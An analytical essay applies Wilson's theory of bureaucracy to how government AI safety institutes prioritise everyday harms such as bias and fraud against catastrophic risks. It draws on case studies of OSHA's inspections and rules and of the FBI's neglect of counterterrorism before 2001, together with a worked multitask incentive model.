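# How Government AI Institutes Choose Between Everyday Harms and Catastrophic Risks: What Theories of Bureaucracy Predict

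## Why an agency's written goal does not settle its work

An AI institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023, and the Japanese government set up a third in February 2024. All three were given the safety of advanced AI as their subject, which covers many kinds of harm. A language model may rank job applicants unfairly by sex or race, write persuasive messages for fraudsters, or help a person with little training to make a biological weapon. A few dozen researchers cannot study all of these harms equally well, and an instruction to work on "AI risk" does not rank them, so someone inside the institute or above it has to choose. Scholars of public administration have studied such choices in older agencies for decades. One of the most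 influential, the American political scientist James Q. Wilson, thought an agency's written goal was a poor guide to what its staff do all day.

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared the British, American and Japanese bodies as they stood in October 2024. All three centred on evaluations, which use set tasks to test what an AI system can do and how it behaves. Only the British institute had published much concrete evaluation work by then, and the Japanese one had ruled out doing its own research and development. Staff also carry out research, help write guidelines and protocols for industry, and work with companies and foreign counterparts. None of the three could order a company to do anything. They relied on developers to hand over their models, though Araujo and colleagues think the prospect of tougher rules probably made companies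 more willing. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, both tests models and regulates the whole European AI market. The British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. The British government renamed the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American government turned the US AI Safety Institute (the US centre) into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

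The founding texts lean towards catastrophic risks but do not settle which harms an institute should work on. At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for AI that is safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. Testing for discrimination would fit that description. The signatories also expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned disinformation. By May 2024 UK AISI was testing whether models could help with cyber attacks, whether they had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, whether they could act on their own in ways that people would struggle to control, and how easily users could get round their safeguards. The American plan of the same month covered both near-term and long-term problems, so it did not exclude any kind of harm.

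Some analysts objected that the institutes had specialised too far and might neglect fairness and bias. Araujo and colleagues describe a division of labour that would answer this objection, in which sector agencies deal with the effects of AI in their own fields and one dedicated body keeps up with the most advanced models. This is a reasonable defence of a narrow institute, but it holds only where another agency takes up the discrimination and fraud cases. It also does not explain how weapons and cyber attacks came to be on the narrow list.

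### Goals, tasks and the people who do them

Wilson (1989) based his book *Bureaucracy* on studies of American agencies as different as the Forest Service, the CIA and the public schools. His argument depends on the difference between a goal, which is what the law or a minister says an agency is for, and a task, which is what its front-line staff do each day. In a review of the book, the policy consultant who writes as davekasten quotes Wilson's remark that goals and tasks "are not connected in the straightforward way" that people assume when they treat tasks as means to ends. For example, nobody could deduce a diplomat's daily work from the goal of promoting the long-range security and well-being of the United States.

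Agency goals are vague because the legislatures, courts, politicians and interest groups that set them disagree, Wilson argues in *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*. If a welfare office pays every claim within 24 hours, one senator will be pleased and another will complain that ineligible people are getting money, and no objective standard fixes the right balance between speed and accuracy. In some agencies, nobody can even see whether staff have met the goal. Wilson suggests that bureau chiefs at the State Department, for example, could not prove that they had met their objectives. Business managers can judge results by profit, so they have good reason to define their subordinates' work closely. Government managers spend much of the day satisfying outside demands, and other influences end up defining their subordinates' tasks.

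Those influences act mostly on the lowest level of staff. Donald Kettl, in The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown*, describes the three levels in Wilson's scheme. Operators do the agency's basic work and pass on the accepted way of doing it. Managers absorb shocks between the front line and politics. Executives protect the agency's turf and autonomy, build political support and find the money. Kettl uses the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 to show how disconnected these levels can become. The night before the launch, engineers at a contractor, Morton Thiokol, argued that cold weather could make the rocket seals fail. A NASA manager rejected the warning, and the top executives ordered the launch without hearing of the argument. At an AI institute, the operators are the researchers who write and run the tests, so a list of what they tested is stronger evidence of the institute's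 priorities than a director's speech.

Wilson's *Bureaucracy* has four chapters on operators, covering circumstances, beliefs, interests and culture. Circumstances are the demands of the situation. A patrol officer who walks into a quarrel has to calm it down, and Wilson's earlier research on police, as Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* recounts, found that keeping order defined the job more than enforcing the law did. For an evaluator, the circumstance might be a model that a company plans to release in two weeks. Beliefs include prior training and the expectations of professional peers. The British and American institutes both recruited well-known safety researchers early on. The British institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on having AI systems debate one another so that people can check them, and the American institute hired Paul Christiano,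 a pioneer of training models on human judgements of their answers. People with that background arrive with a view of which AI dangers are serious. Interests are the outside groups that press for one kind of work over another.

An agency's culture is the lasting, shared way its staff see their central task and their relations with others. Wilson said an agency has a mission when its staff widely share and endorse one view of that task. According to Contemporary Thinkers, he thought a strong mission makes an agency easy to run but enormously difficult to change.

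Executives may defend the result even when it means a smaller budget. Wilson collected cases that contradict some economists' models, in which agency heads always want more money, and davekasten lists several. FBI leaders did not want funds for narcotics work, because they did not think their agents could "solve" drug trafficking as they could a kidnapping. The Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp programme, which made up two thirds of its budget. Social Security staff had welcomed longer opening hours when their job was getting pension cheques out on time. After Congress made them responsible for disability benefits, they had to judge who qualified, deadlines slipped and morale collapsed. davekasten concludes that agencies want above all to keep doing what they already do. The cases support only the weaker claim that agencies sometimes refuse growth, because such a list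 leaves out new duties that staff accepted without complaint. Even this weaker claim matters for an AI institute, because a director whose researchers joined to study dangerous capabilities might turn down funded work on child abuse imagery.

### Four kinds of agency

Wilson argues that how well managers can steer their operators depends on what the managers can observe. Outputs are the work an agency does, such as inspections, tests and reports. Outcomes are what changes in the world because of that work. Managers can observe both in production agencies, only outputs in procedural agencies, only outcomes in craft agencies, and neither in coping agencies.

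In a production agency, managers can observe both outputs (the work staff do) and outcomes (its results). In Social Security's pension work, for example, a supervisor can check that a clerk processed the claim and that the pensioner got the right amount. In a procedural agency, managers can observe outputs but not outcomes. Officers in a peacetime army can inspect every drill and rifle, but only a war would show whether the training works. At war, the same army becomes a craft agency, because commanders can no longer see what each squad is doing but can see whether the town fell. Police departments are coping agencies, as Contemporary Thinkers note, where managers have trouble observing either. The sergeant is absent when the officer settles a quarrel, and a fall in crime may have little to do with the police. An agency's type depends on its task and circumstances, and Social Security began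 to look much less like a production agency when its clerks had to assess disability.

An institute that tests models for help with biological weapons is procedural. Its director can read every test report, but a decade without an attack would prove little, since there might have been no attack anyway. An institute that works on fraud can use case counts from police forces and banks, but those counts rise and fall for reasons outside its control. Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, made this point about murder and robbery rates, for which police deserve neither all the blame nor all the credit. Police departments use substitutes such as response times and arrest rates, which almost always measure process and may bear no relation to crime or public order. An institute's equivalents would be the number of models its staff tested, or the share of test tasks that a model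 completed.

Substitutes like these can distort the work itself. Wilson describes how inspectors at the US workplace safety agency wrote up clear-cut safety violations in preference to health hazards that were harder to measure. For the police, he proposed working on a small scale by picking a neighbourhood, recording its condition, intervening, and recording it again. An AI institute could similarly check whether a company's safeguards held better after evaluators had reported a weakness. That would show whether a particular piece of testing was useful, but it would not help the institute rank fraud against weapons.

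### Sorting the harms

Arguments about what AI institutes should do tend to conflate two distinctions. The first is between security risks, which come from a hostile or criminal actor or threaten the state, and social harms, which arise from ordinary use or faulty design without an attacker. The second is between frequent harms to identifiable people and unlikely catastrophes with very large losses.

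| | Social: no attacker | Security: a hostile or criminal actor, or a threat to the state |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent and visible** | Bias in hiring, lending or policing | Fraud; child abuse imagery; most cyber attacks |
| **Rare and catastrophic** | Loss of control that begins as an accident | Biological weapons; a cyber attack that disables a country's essential services; loss of control, where a government treats it as a threat to the state |

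Bias is the only one of the six that is clearly both social and frequent, which may be why people so often use "societal" to mean "everyday". Fraud and child abuse imagery also happen every day, but they are crimes as well. A minister who tells an institute to focus on security instead of social harm could therefore move its researchers from bias to fraud without bringing the institute any closer to working on catastrophes. An institute can also move from common harms to rare ones without having any enemy in mind, if its staff come to worry about loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts in ways people cannot stop or correct.

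Two of the placements are rough. Cyber attacks belong in both rows because small ones are constant and catastrophic ones are rare. A government can file loss of control under either heading, since it starts without an attacker but the catastrophic version would threaten the state. Small cases of an AI system getting around its limits may also be common long before a disastrous one occurs. The harms in the frequent row also differ in how easily they are noticed. The victim of a fraud usually finds out, but a rejected job applicant rarely learns that a model marked her down, and bias tends to come to light when researchers compare outcomes across groups.

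### Four forces and a rival

Wilson describes four forces that could decide where in this table an institute puts its people: measurable outputs, culture, political principals and constituency support. They lead to different expectations, any of which could turn out to be wrong.

Measurable outputs should draw staff towards work that they can finish, count and show to a superior. In most older agencies, that would be work on frequent harms, which come with complaints and victims, so the simplest prediction is that an AI institute will drift towards fraud and bias. Years of work on biological weapons or loss of control would count against this prediction. But a test suite produces a score even for a harm that has never happened, so an institute whose product is testing can generate numbers about catastrophes too. A weaker prediction is that staff will prefer questions with a definite pass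 or fail, whatever the subject. Cyber attack tests fit this well, since a model either breaks into the test computer or does not. Heavy investment in questions that nobody yet knows how to score would count against even this weaker prediction.

If culture determines an institute's priorities, they should reflect who its first researchers were and outlast changes of minister and name. An institute staffed by AI safety researchers would keep working on dangerous capabilities and loss of control, while one formed among measurement scientists, as the US centre was inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would favour methods and standards. Staff would resist new subjects or give them few resources. This prediction fails if the same people switch subjects quickly and without resistance when told to.

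A political principal is a minister, president, legislature or parent department that can fund, direct, staff or close an agency. If principals decide what an institute does, its work should change soon after they do, in the direction they announce, regardless of recent test results. UK AISI sits directly within one ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. American agencies answer to many principals, and Wilson, as quoted by Contemporary Thinkers, compared American policymaking to a barroom brawl that anybody can join. One might therefore expect clearer changes of direction in London and more contradictory signals in Washington. If an institute kept running the same tests under a new name and a new minister's speeches, that would be strong evidence that culture shapes its work more than principals do.

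An agency has constituency support when organised groups outside it gain from its work and defend it. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many, because a small group with much at stake finds it easier to organise. Protection from a catastrophe benefits nearly everyone a little, while any burden of testing falls on a handful of companies. On that reasoning, work on rare risks should have few defenders unless a campaigner or official takes it up, and an institute should lean towards work that the companies find useful. Critics already worried in 2024 that the institutes' closeness to industry might affect their impartiality. Civil rights groups support work on bias, and child protection charities support work on child abuse imagery, so this explanation also predicts that both would survive. Evidence against it would be an institute dropping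 either one despite those supporters, or repeatedly publishing findings that the companies dislike. Outside support may be less solid than the word "constituency" suggests. *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies*, by Wilson's former student John DiIulio in The Regulatory Review, quotes Wilson's view that agencies now face "a fiercely competitive collection of critics" where they might once have had loyal allies.

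A rival explanation is that an institute simply follows the evidence of danger. On this view, its staff test for biological weapons because models are getting better at biology, and they would move on if the results changed. Priorities should then shift after new findings or incidents, and two institutes with access to the same models should converge even if their governments disagree. It would count against this explanation if institutes with the same evidence had different priorities, or if changes of direction followed elections more closely than test results. One problem with the explanation is that an institute produces much of its evidence itself. Evaluators who look for cyber skills will learn a lot about those skills and nothing about discrimination in lending, and their findings will then seem to justify more cyber tests.

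An institute's heavy work on cyber attack does not help distinguish between these explanations, because nearly all of them predict it. The subject is easy to score, interests technical staff, worries ministers, costs companies money and shows rapid change in test results. Bias and loss of control are better tests, because the explanations make conflicting predictions about them.

### How much a theory of agencies can predict

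Wilson would have distrusted any strong claim to predict an agency's choices from a list of forces. In the preface to *Bureaucracy*, as davekasten quotes it, he wrote that he had "grave doubts that anything worth calling 'organization theory' will ever exist". According to DiIulio's essay in The Regulatory Review, he also warned readers that the book "is not very theoretical, neither is it very practical". He doubted such a theory because government agencies are "not billiard balls". When officials are free to choose, he wrote, some of their choices reflect workload, some their colleagues' opinions, and some their own convictions. A force is a pressure on people with discretion, so two directors under the same pressure may act differently.

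Comparisons between agencies have limits too. Carpenter (2020), in *On Categories and the Countability of Things Bureaucratic*, warns that some comparisons of bureaucracies are mathematically nonsensical. He credits Wilson with more care than many of his successors because Wilson set conditions on his comparisons within and across categories. A thousand factory inspections and thirty model evaluations are both outputs, but their sum or ratio is meaningless. AI institutes are also young and small, and most cannot issue orders, whereas the agencies Wilson studied often had thousands of staff and legal powers.

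Because of these doubts, the theories cannot forecast, say, the share of an institute's budget that will go to biology in a given year. They can still predict direction and timing under stated conditions. Given a vague goal, a certain kind of staff and a certain kind of political master, they can predict which cell of the table the work will lean towards and which sorts of event will change it. For example, if a new minister arrives in spring with new instructions, no important test result or incident intervenes, and by winter the same researchers are publishing on different harms, then political principals are the most likely cause of the change. This would also count against the cultural explanation, which would have gained support if the researchers had kept working on the same harms.

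## The US workplace safety agency: injuries that can be counted, diseases that cannot

Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in December 1970 to give every American worker, "so far as possible", safe and healthful working conditions. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) opened in April 1971 to enforce it. The law did not rank safety and health, but officials knew much more about injuries than about disease. The National Safety Council estimated in 1970 that more than 14,000 people a year died on the job and 2.2 million suffered disabling injuries. The figures for disease were 390,000 cases and as many as 100,000 deaths a year, which Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *Government comes to the workplace*, explain were extrapolated from a single study. *Liberalism at Work*, a history of the agency up to the mid-1980s, reports published estimates ranging from 10,000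 to 210,000 deaths.

Occupational disease kills thousands of people a year by even the lowest of these estimates, so it is not a rare catastrophe. It resembles one only in that staff who prevent it cannot see that they have succeeded. OSHA had to deal with both injuries and disease under the same law and the same labour secretary, so it is a good place to test whether staff drift towards work they can count.

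### What one visit can establish

Wilson used OSHA's inspectors as an example of officials who favor clear-cut problems over more important ones. In davekasten's summary, the inspectors preferred clear-cut safety violations, which did little harm, and neglected health hazards, which mattered more.

Most OSHA rules specify physical features, such as the height of a railing, which an inspector can check in a single visit, as Nichols and Zeckhauser point out. Health rules more often limit exposure. The asbestos rule, for example, limited the average concentration of fibres in the air over eight hours, so an inspector needed samples from a whole shift. Exposure also varies from day to day. When OSHA set its limit for coke oven emissions, it relied on measurements at an Alabama steel plant, where workers in every job had been below the limit on at least one of three days, but many of the other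 samples were much higher.

Diseases are also harder to trace to their causes than injuries are. If a press crushes a worker's hand, everyone knows when it happened and which machine did it. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine a substance that raises the risk of lung cancer by one percentage point 20 years later, and conclude that even the most observant workers would probably not notice. Many of the cases doctors see today result from working conditions in earlier decades, so a health inspector who does excellent work this year may retire before the statistics show its effect.

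Supervisors wanted evidence of activity. In *Politics and Polarity*, Levin wrote in 1979 that inspectors still had strong motives to cite long lists of violations to show they were doing a "good job". Levin knew the agency from inside as a former Labor Department lawyer and deputy director of President Carter's task force on workplace safety, but he was also arguing for its reform. An afternoon in a machine shop could produce a long list of violations, while a day of air sampling might produce one or none.

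### Where the inspections went

OSHA's rules focused on safety more than health even before its inspectors had made any choices. Congress had allowed the agency to adopt existing federal and private standards without the usual public procedure, and within about a month it adopted more than 4,000 of them. Committees made up mostly of safety experts had written the private standards as voluntary guidelines. The adopted standards included a requirement for split toilet seats and some 140 rules on portable wooden ladders. In 1975 the head of OSHA's standards office estimated that about 98% of the agency's standards concerned safety.

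That percentage makes the health rules look scarcer than they were. Page and Munsing's *Occupational Health and the Federal Government* noted in 1974 that the package also contained exposure limits for about 400 toxic substances, which could be counted as one table or as 400 rules. *Liberalism at Work* counts only 20 of the 400 as actual limits, although it later describes OSHA as regulating 410 substances. However the limits are counted, an inspector who cited mostly safety violations did so partly because most of the rules he enforced were safety rules. Decisions about where to send inspectors are better evidence for Wilson's claim, because managers had more freedom in making them.

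OSHA had a special programme for five health hazards: asbestos, lead, silica, cotton dust and carbon monoxide. Its operations manual ranked the programme above routine inspections. But Page and Munsing found that the programme accounted for only 147 of the agency's 5,882 inspections (2.5%) in January 1974. Over ten months, 45 cotton dust inspections covered 944 of an estimated 800,000 exposed workers. About half of the programme's inspections in that period (897 of 1,777) were for carbon monoxide, which can kill within hours. This is consistent with inspectors preferring harms with a quick and obvious cause, although other explanations are possible.

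Page and Munsing suggest a mechanism close to Wilson's. The directors of OSHA's area offices wanted to report a high number of inspections, and they may have neglected health inspections because those took longer. Page and Munsing did not interview the directors about this. They also give a simpler explanation, which is that OSHA had too few industrial hygienists, the specialists who carry out health inspections. It had only 68 in the field at the end of 1972, and in May 1973 three area offices had none. The shortage does not wholly replace the first explanation, since an agency that valued health work more might have hired more hygienists.

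Page and Munsing describe a case that difficulty of measurement cannot explain. Scientists from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the research body that advises OSHA, sampled the air in a plant in Tyler, Texas, and found illegal levels of asbestos dust. They told OSHA, which took no action. Inspectors visited and issued citations only after NIOSH officials had informed a union and the union had complained. OSHA already had the evidence, and the request from an organised group made the difference.

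Health inspections rose from 8% of the agency's inspections in 1976 to 19% in 1979 and never exceeded 20% up to 1984, according to *Liberalism at Work*, though another passage in the same chapter puts the 1979 share at a quarter. Health violations were only 9% of all violations in 1979, while missing guards and other machinery faults, just one type of safety hazard, regularly made up more than a quarter.

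The rise between 1976 and 1979 took place under Eula Bingham, a professor of public health whom Carter chose to run the agency. OSHA revoked about 1,000 trivial rules and told its inspectors to look for serious health violations. Total inspections fell by about a third from roughly 77,000 in 1976. On those figures, health inspections rose from about 6,000 a year to nearly 10,000, while safety inspections fell from about 70,000 to about 40,000. A determined head of the agency could evidently move inspectors towards disease, although this made the total look worse. At least three quarters of inspections still concerned safety.

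### The rule-writers turned to disease

The staff who wrote new rules behaved differently from the inspectors. After OSHA adopted its first package of rules, most of its major new ones concerned health. It issued 15 major health rules between 1971 and 1984, and 11 set exposure levels. The other four covered chemical labelling, workers' access to their medical records, a general policy on cancer-causing substances, and safe handling of 14 particular carcinogens. OSHA also issued 15 new safety standards between 1971 and 1976, but only one, on mechanical power presses, was major.

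This does not fit a simple version of Wilson's claim, in which everyone at the agency avoids disease because it is hard to see. It fits better given what each group of staff produced. An inspector who spent a week on air sampling had less to report than a colleague who spent it on ladders. A rule-writer who finished a standard on lead had as much to show as one who finished a standard on presses, and probably more, because unions and newspapers cared about it. The leaders' backgrounds also helped, since Bingham and her predecessor, Morton Corn, had both come from academic careers in occupational health.

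OSHA issued rules fastest when the cause of a disease was easy to identify. In January 1974 B. F. Goodrich reported that several workers at its plastics factory in Louisville had died from angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer. Investigators found four deaths within five years at the plant, when the whole country usually had about 21 a year. The workers had handled vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic. OSHA quickly cut its exposure limit for the gas by a factor of 500. If the gas had caused an ordinary lung cancer instead, the same number of deaths would probably have gone unnoticed among the many that smoking causes.

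Other rules took almost three years on average, and the coke oven standard took five. The Center for Public Integrity's *Unequal Risk* (2015) counted only 36 health standards since 1971 and found that OSHA still relied on mostly outdated limits for the 470 substances it regulated. OSHA issued 11 health standards in the 1990s but only two in the 14 years after 2001, one of them under a court order. It has since completed rules on silica (2016) and beryllium (2017), both of which it had been considering for decades.

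Since fiscal year 2025, OSHA has also measured its own work with an Enforcement Impact Index, which replaced an earlier weighting system and gives extra weight to inspections that use significant resources or address priority hazards. OSHA says that these often involve complex cases, such as health hazards. An agency needs such weights only if a plain count makes long inspections look like poor performance, so OSHA has in effect admitted that Wilson had found a real problem. The index does not increase OSHA's capacity to inspect. Inspectors fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026), and OSHA carried out 30,273 inspections in fiscal 2025, about two fifths of the 1976 number.

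### Courts, companies and the White House

Tracing a disease to its cause was no harder in 1981 than in 1978, so the change of president better explains why OSHA began issuing fewer health rules. OSHA issued six major health standards in 1978 alone, on benzene, arsenic, lead, cotton dust, acrylonitrile and the pesticide DBCP. After President Reagan took office in 1981, he chose Thorne Auchter, a construction executive, to succeed Bingham, and Auchter oversaw three in three years.

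White House review had slowed OSHA even before Reagan. From late 1975 the agency tried to issue 13 health standards together, but President Ford's staff required a detailed economic justification for each, and only the coke oven rule came out before he left office. Reagan then required the White House budget office to approve every new rule. Industry also put pressure on both the agency and the politicians who oversaw it. George Guenther, OSHA's first head, suggested in a memorandum that the agency avoid controversial standards for a time, and described OSHA as a "sales point" for winning business support for Nixon's re-election. Carter, who mostly backed Bingham, refused a stricter rule on beryllium after his energy and defence secretaries argued that the metal was vital to national security.

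Court rulings did lasting damage to OSHA's regulation of toxic substances. In 1980 the Supreme Court overturned the benzene standard because OSHA had not shown a "significant risk". In 1989 the agency tried to avoid its slow method of regulating one substance at a time by setting or tightening 376 exposure limits in a single rule. Companies sued over limits they thought too strict, and unions sued over limits they thought too lenient. Three years later an appeals court struck down all 376. According to the Center for Public Integrity, OSHA later drew up a list of 60 priority substances, cut it to 20 and then to seven, and studied those for several years without proposing a standard for any of them.

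These explanations are partly tied to measurement, because the benefits of preventing disease are uncertain and opponents can dispute them. OSHA estimated that its rule on chemical labelling would bring benefits of $5.2 billion, twice its cost. The budget office replied that this was 80 times too high and put the benefits at about $65 million. The administration then brought in an economist, who estimated $2.85 billion, just above the cost, and Vice-President Bush approved the rule. Such wide disagreement among competent people gives politicians a great deal of freedom to choose an estimate. Courts that demand proof of significant risk create a similar difficulty, because that proof is hardest to supply for a disease that takes 20 years to appear.

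The difficulty of counting diseases thus explains the mix of inspections better than it explains the number of rules. It can help explain why health inspections stayed such a small share of the total even under the agency's most sympathetic leadership, but not why that share doubled in three years.

### The arithmetic of two tasks

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) modeled a general version of this problem, in which one person has several tasks and a supervisor can measure some of them better than others. For example, an official might divide her effort between finding safety violations (e₁) and finding the causes of disease (e₂). The model writes the cost of her effort as ½e′Ce, where e is the pair of efforts and C is a two-by-two matrix. If C has 1 on the diagonal and 0.25 off it, the cost is ½e₁² + ½e₂² + 0.25e₁e₂. The last term represents the competition between the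 tasks, since time spent on one makes the other harder to fit in.

The supervisor cannot see effort. For each task she sees a signal, effort plus a random error, and she ties a reward to it, with weight β₁ for safety and β₂ for disease. The official works on each task until the burden of a little more effort equals the reward for it, which means Ce = β, or e = C⁻¹β. Larger weights draw out more effort, but they also make the official's reward depend more on luck, and the supervisor has to compensate her for that. Let p be the value of each task to the supervisor, r the official's dislike of risk, and Σ the matrix with the variances of the two errors on its diagonal. The best weights are then β = (I + rCΣ)⁻¹p, where I is the identity matrix, with 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

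Suppose the tasks are equally valuable, so p = (1, 1), and r = 1. The error has a variance of 0.25 for safety and 4 for disease. The matrix I + rCΣ then has the rows (1.25, 1) and (0.0625, 5), and the best weights are about 0.65 for safety and 0.19 for disease. For disease, the condition Ce = β gives e₂ + 0.25e₁ = 0.19. Safety effort e₁ is 0.64, so the competition term 0.25e₁ is 0.16, and the official puts only 0.03 into disease. If the supervisor could see effort directly, she would have the official put 0.8 into each task.

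| Error variance (safety, disease) | Reward weights (safety, disease) | Effort (safety, disease) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| 0.25, 0.25 | 0.76, 0.76 | 0.61, 0.61 |
| 0.25, 4 | 0.65, 0.19 | 0.64, 0.03 |
| 0.25, 5 | 0.64, 0.16 | 0.64, 0 |

The supervisor in this example cares about disease as much as safety and sets the best possible rewards, yet the official almost ignores disease. The supervisor would put a weight of 0.8 on safety if the tasks did not compete, but she lowers it to 0.65 because a stronger reward would lead the official to neglect disease altogether. Bingham did something similar when she revoked trivial rules and let the number of inspections fall. The variances are illustrative and do not come from inspection data, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size at OSHA.

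For an agency, β is better read as career credit and overseers' attention, such as the credit an area director gets for the number of inspections reported to Washington, because agencies rarely pay bonuses and nobody at OSHA chose weights with a formula. The rule e = C⁻¹β still describes how effort responds, however the weights are set. If overseers look only at the number of inspections, disease gets zero weight and therefore zero effort.

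The model fits OSHA loosely in two places. First, hygienists carry out the health inspections, so safety and disease compete more for an area director's budget than for one inspector's time. Second, officials in the model care only about reward and effort, but some real officials cared about disease. Elisa Braver, a former OSHA epidemiologist, told the Center for Public Integrity that the health staff had worked "crazy, crazy hours" under Bingham and became demoralised under Auchter when they no longer had enough to do. Such staff would work on disease without any reward, which the model as set out here does not account for.

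### When the test itself can be counted

An AI institute's work on rare risks is easier to measure than an OSHA hygienist's work, because the institute's staff can count test scores and reports, as UK AISI's do, even for a harm that has never happened. In the two-task example, this is like cutting the measurement error on the hard-to-see task from 4 to 0.25, which raises effort on that task from 0.03 to 0.61. OSHA's record therefore gives little reason to expect a testing body to drift towards everyday harms just because they are visible.

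OSHA's experience gives more reason to expect AI institutes to drift towards work that staff can score. A months-long study of whether a chatbot helps novices do better in a real laboratory should then attract less effort than a hacking exercise. The scores could also be a weak guide to danger. OSHA's inspections and violations both peaked in 1976, when almost all the violations were minor, and Levin reports that the country's rate of serious injuries rose by 15% between 1972 and 1977. Hiring in economic upturns pushes injury rates up, so the rise does not prove that the inspections failed, but the count of violations could not show that they had worked either.

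Evaluators can also score bias, for example by giving a model the same job application under different names and comparing the rankings. Measurable outputs alone therefore cannot explain why an institute would test whether a model helps with biological weapons but not whether it is biased in hiring.

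## The FBI before September 2001: criminal cases over terrorism prevention

OSHA's inspectors mostly did the work that their superiors could count. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) also counted its results, but by the 1990s it had a culture built by generations of staff around one view of the job, which OSHA lacked in its early years. An agent's work was to solve a crime, arrest the person responsible and help to convict him. Although the FBI is a security agency, it put most of its agents on frequent crimes such as fraud and drug trafficking, and few on terrorism, which was rare in the United States but could kill hundreds of people in one attack. An agency's focus on security therefore does little to predict whether its staff will work on rare catastrophes.

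### How the bureau trained, promoted and honoured its staff

Zegart (2007), in *Spying Blind*, asked why the CIA and the FBI failed to adapt to terrorism after the Cold War. She used documents that readers can check and interviews with 75 current and former officials, 70 of them anonymous. She traces the FBI's culture to J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the bureau from 1924 to 1972. Hoover judged each field office by its numbers of arrests and convictions, and he cooperated only with film producers and reporters who showed his agents in a good light. In the films, agents worked the streets with guns in hand and always caught the criminal. The attitude, which one veteran summed up as "real men don't type", lasted into the 1990s.

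Wilson's example of FBI leaders who turned down money for narcotics work reflects the same view of the job. Terrorism prevention fitted that view even less well, because an agent could solve a bombing by catching the bomber but had nothing to solve if an attack never took place.

The FBI gave new agents little training in counterterrorism. According to *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, only three days of their 16-week course dealt with terrorism and foreign spies. Zegart puts it at 28 hours out of 680, less than the time new agents received for holidays. Agents who had worked on crime were far more likely to get the best jobs, such as running a field office, so most managers had little experience of counterterrorism. One former agent told Zegart that in the late 1980s and early 1990s counterterrorism was a "dumping area for problem children".

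Zegart also read the citations for the Presidential Rank Award, the civil service's highest honour, which 92 FBI officials won between 1992 and 2001. The bureau displayed the winners' photographs outside the director's office. Criminal work accounted for 54 of the awards, and counterterrorism and counterintelligence together for 14. The share for those two fields rose from 12% in the first five years to 18% in the next five, but the number of their winners honoured for preventing attacks or espionage fell from four of five to two of nine. The numbers are small enough that this drop could be chance, but it fits the rest of the record, in which agents treated terrorism as another kind of crime to solve after it happened.

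Prevention also needs analysts who compare cases and look for patterns, but the bureau gave them very low status. It usually hired them from its administrative staff, sometimes as a reward for good work in another post. Personnel rules barred them from senior positions, and colleagues had them answer telephones and empty the bins. An internal review found that 66% of the analysts were not qualified for analytical work.

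### How many agents worked on terrorism

The best-known figure for the bureau's neglect of terrorism comes from a 2004 staff paper of the 9/11 Commission. *Law Enforcement, Counterterrorism, and Intelligence Collection in the United States* says that about 1,300 agents, or 6% of all personnel, worked on counterterrorism on 11 September 2001. This compares agents with a workforce that includes clerks, analysts and technicians. *The Federal Bureau of Investigation*, from the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, counts about 27,800 employees in 2003, including 11,400 agents. If the bureau was about the same size in 2001, the 1,300 agents were closer to 5% of all staff and made up 11% of agents. Even 11% is very few for a subject that the bureau had ranked first since 1998.

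The Commission's staff also reported that by 2000 twice as many agents worked on drugs as on counterterrorism. The notes to *Counterterrorism Evolves* cite 2003 congressional testimony by Dick Thornburgh, a former attorney general, for this comparison. Figures from the department's auditors roughly agree. *The Internal Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization* lists 2,279 funded field posts for organised crime and drugs combined in fiscal year 2000, 2,460 for white-collar crime and 2,004 for violent crime.

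The number of drug agents complicates Wilson's example, because FBI leaders had evidently accepted a subject that their predecessors resisted. Drug investigations end in arrests and convictions, so agents could take them on without changing their idea of good work. The FBI's culture seems to have been built around the criminal case as a method more than around particular crimes.

### What happened to the 1998 plan

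In their first budget request after terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, FBI leaders told Congress that "merely solving this type of crime is not enough" and that the bureau had to prevent attacks. In May 1998 the deputy director, Robert Bryant, issued a five-year plan that, for the first time in the bureau's history, made national and economic security, including counterterrorism, the top priority. The plan ranked crimes against individuals and property last. It also called for trained analysts and a national system for sharing intelligence.

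Bryant's priorities then depended on 56 field offices, whose heads could largely choose what their agents worked on. Louis Freeh, the director from 1993 to 2001, had increased their independence by cutting headquarters staff. The bureau judged performance mainly by arrests, indictments, prosecutions and convictions, so an office that moved agents from bank robbery to terrorism would have had fewer to report. A former official told Zegart that when Freeh instructed the office heads to prevent crimes as well as solve them, one asked whether he would be "evaluated in Cleveland on white-collar crime that doesn't take place".

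Offices outside New York had even less to gain from working on al Qaeda. To avoid duplication, the bureau gave each major investigation to a single "office of origin". New York had all the cases on Osama bin Laden, al Qaeda's leader, and other offices received no credit for working on them. Across the country, managers often took agents off counterterrorism to help with big criminal cases. Counterterrorism spending, which had tripled in the mid-1990s, stayed about level from 1998 to 2001.

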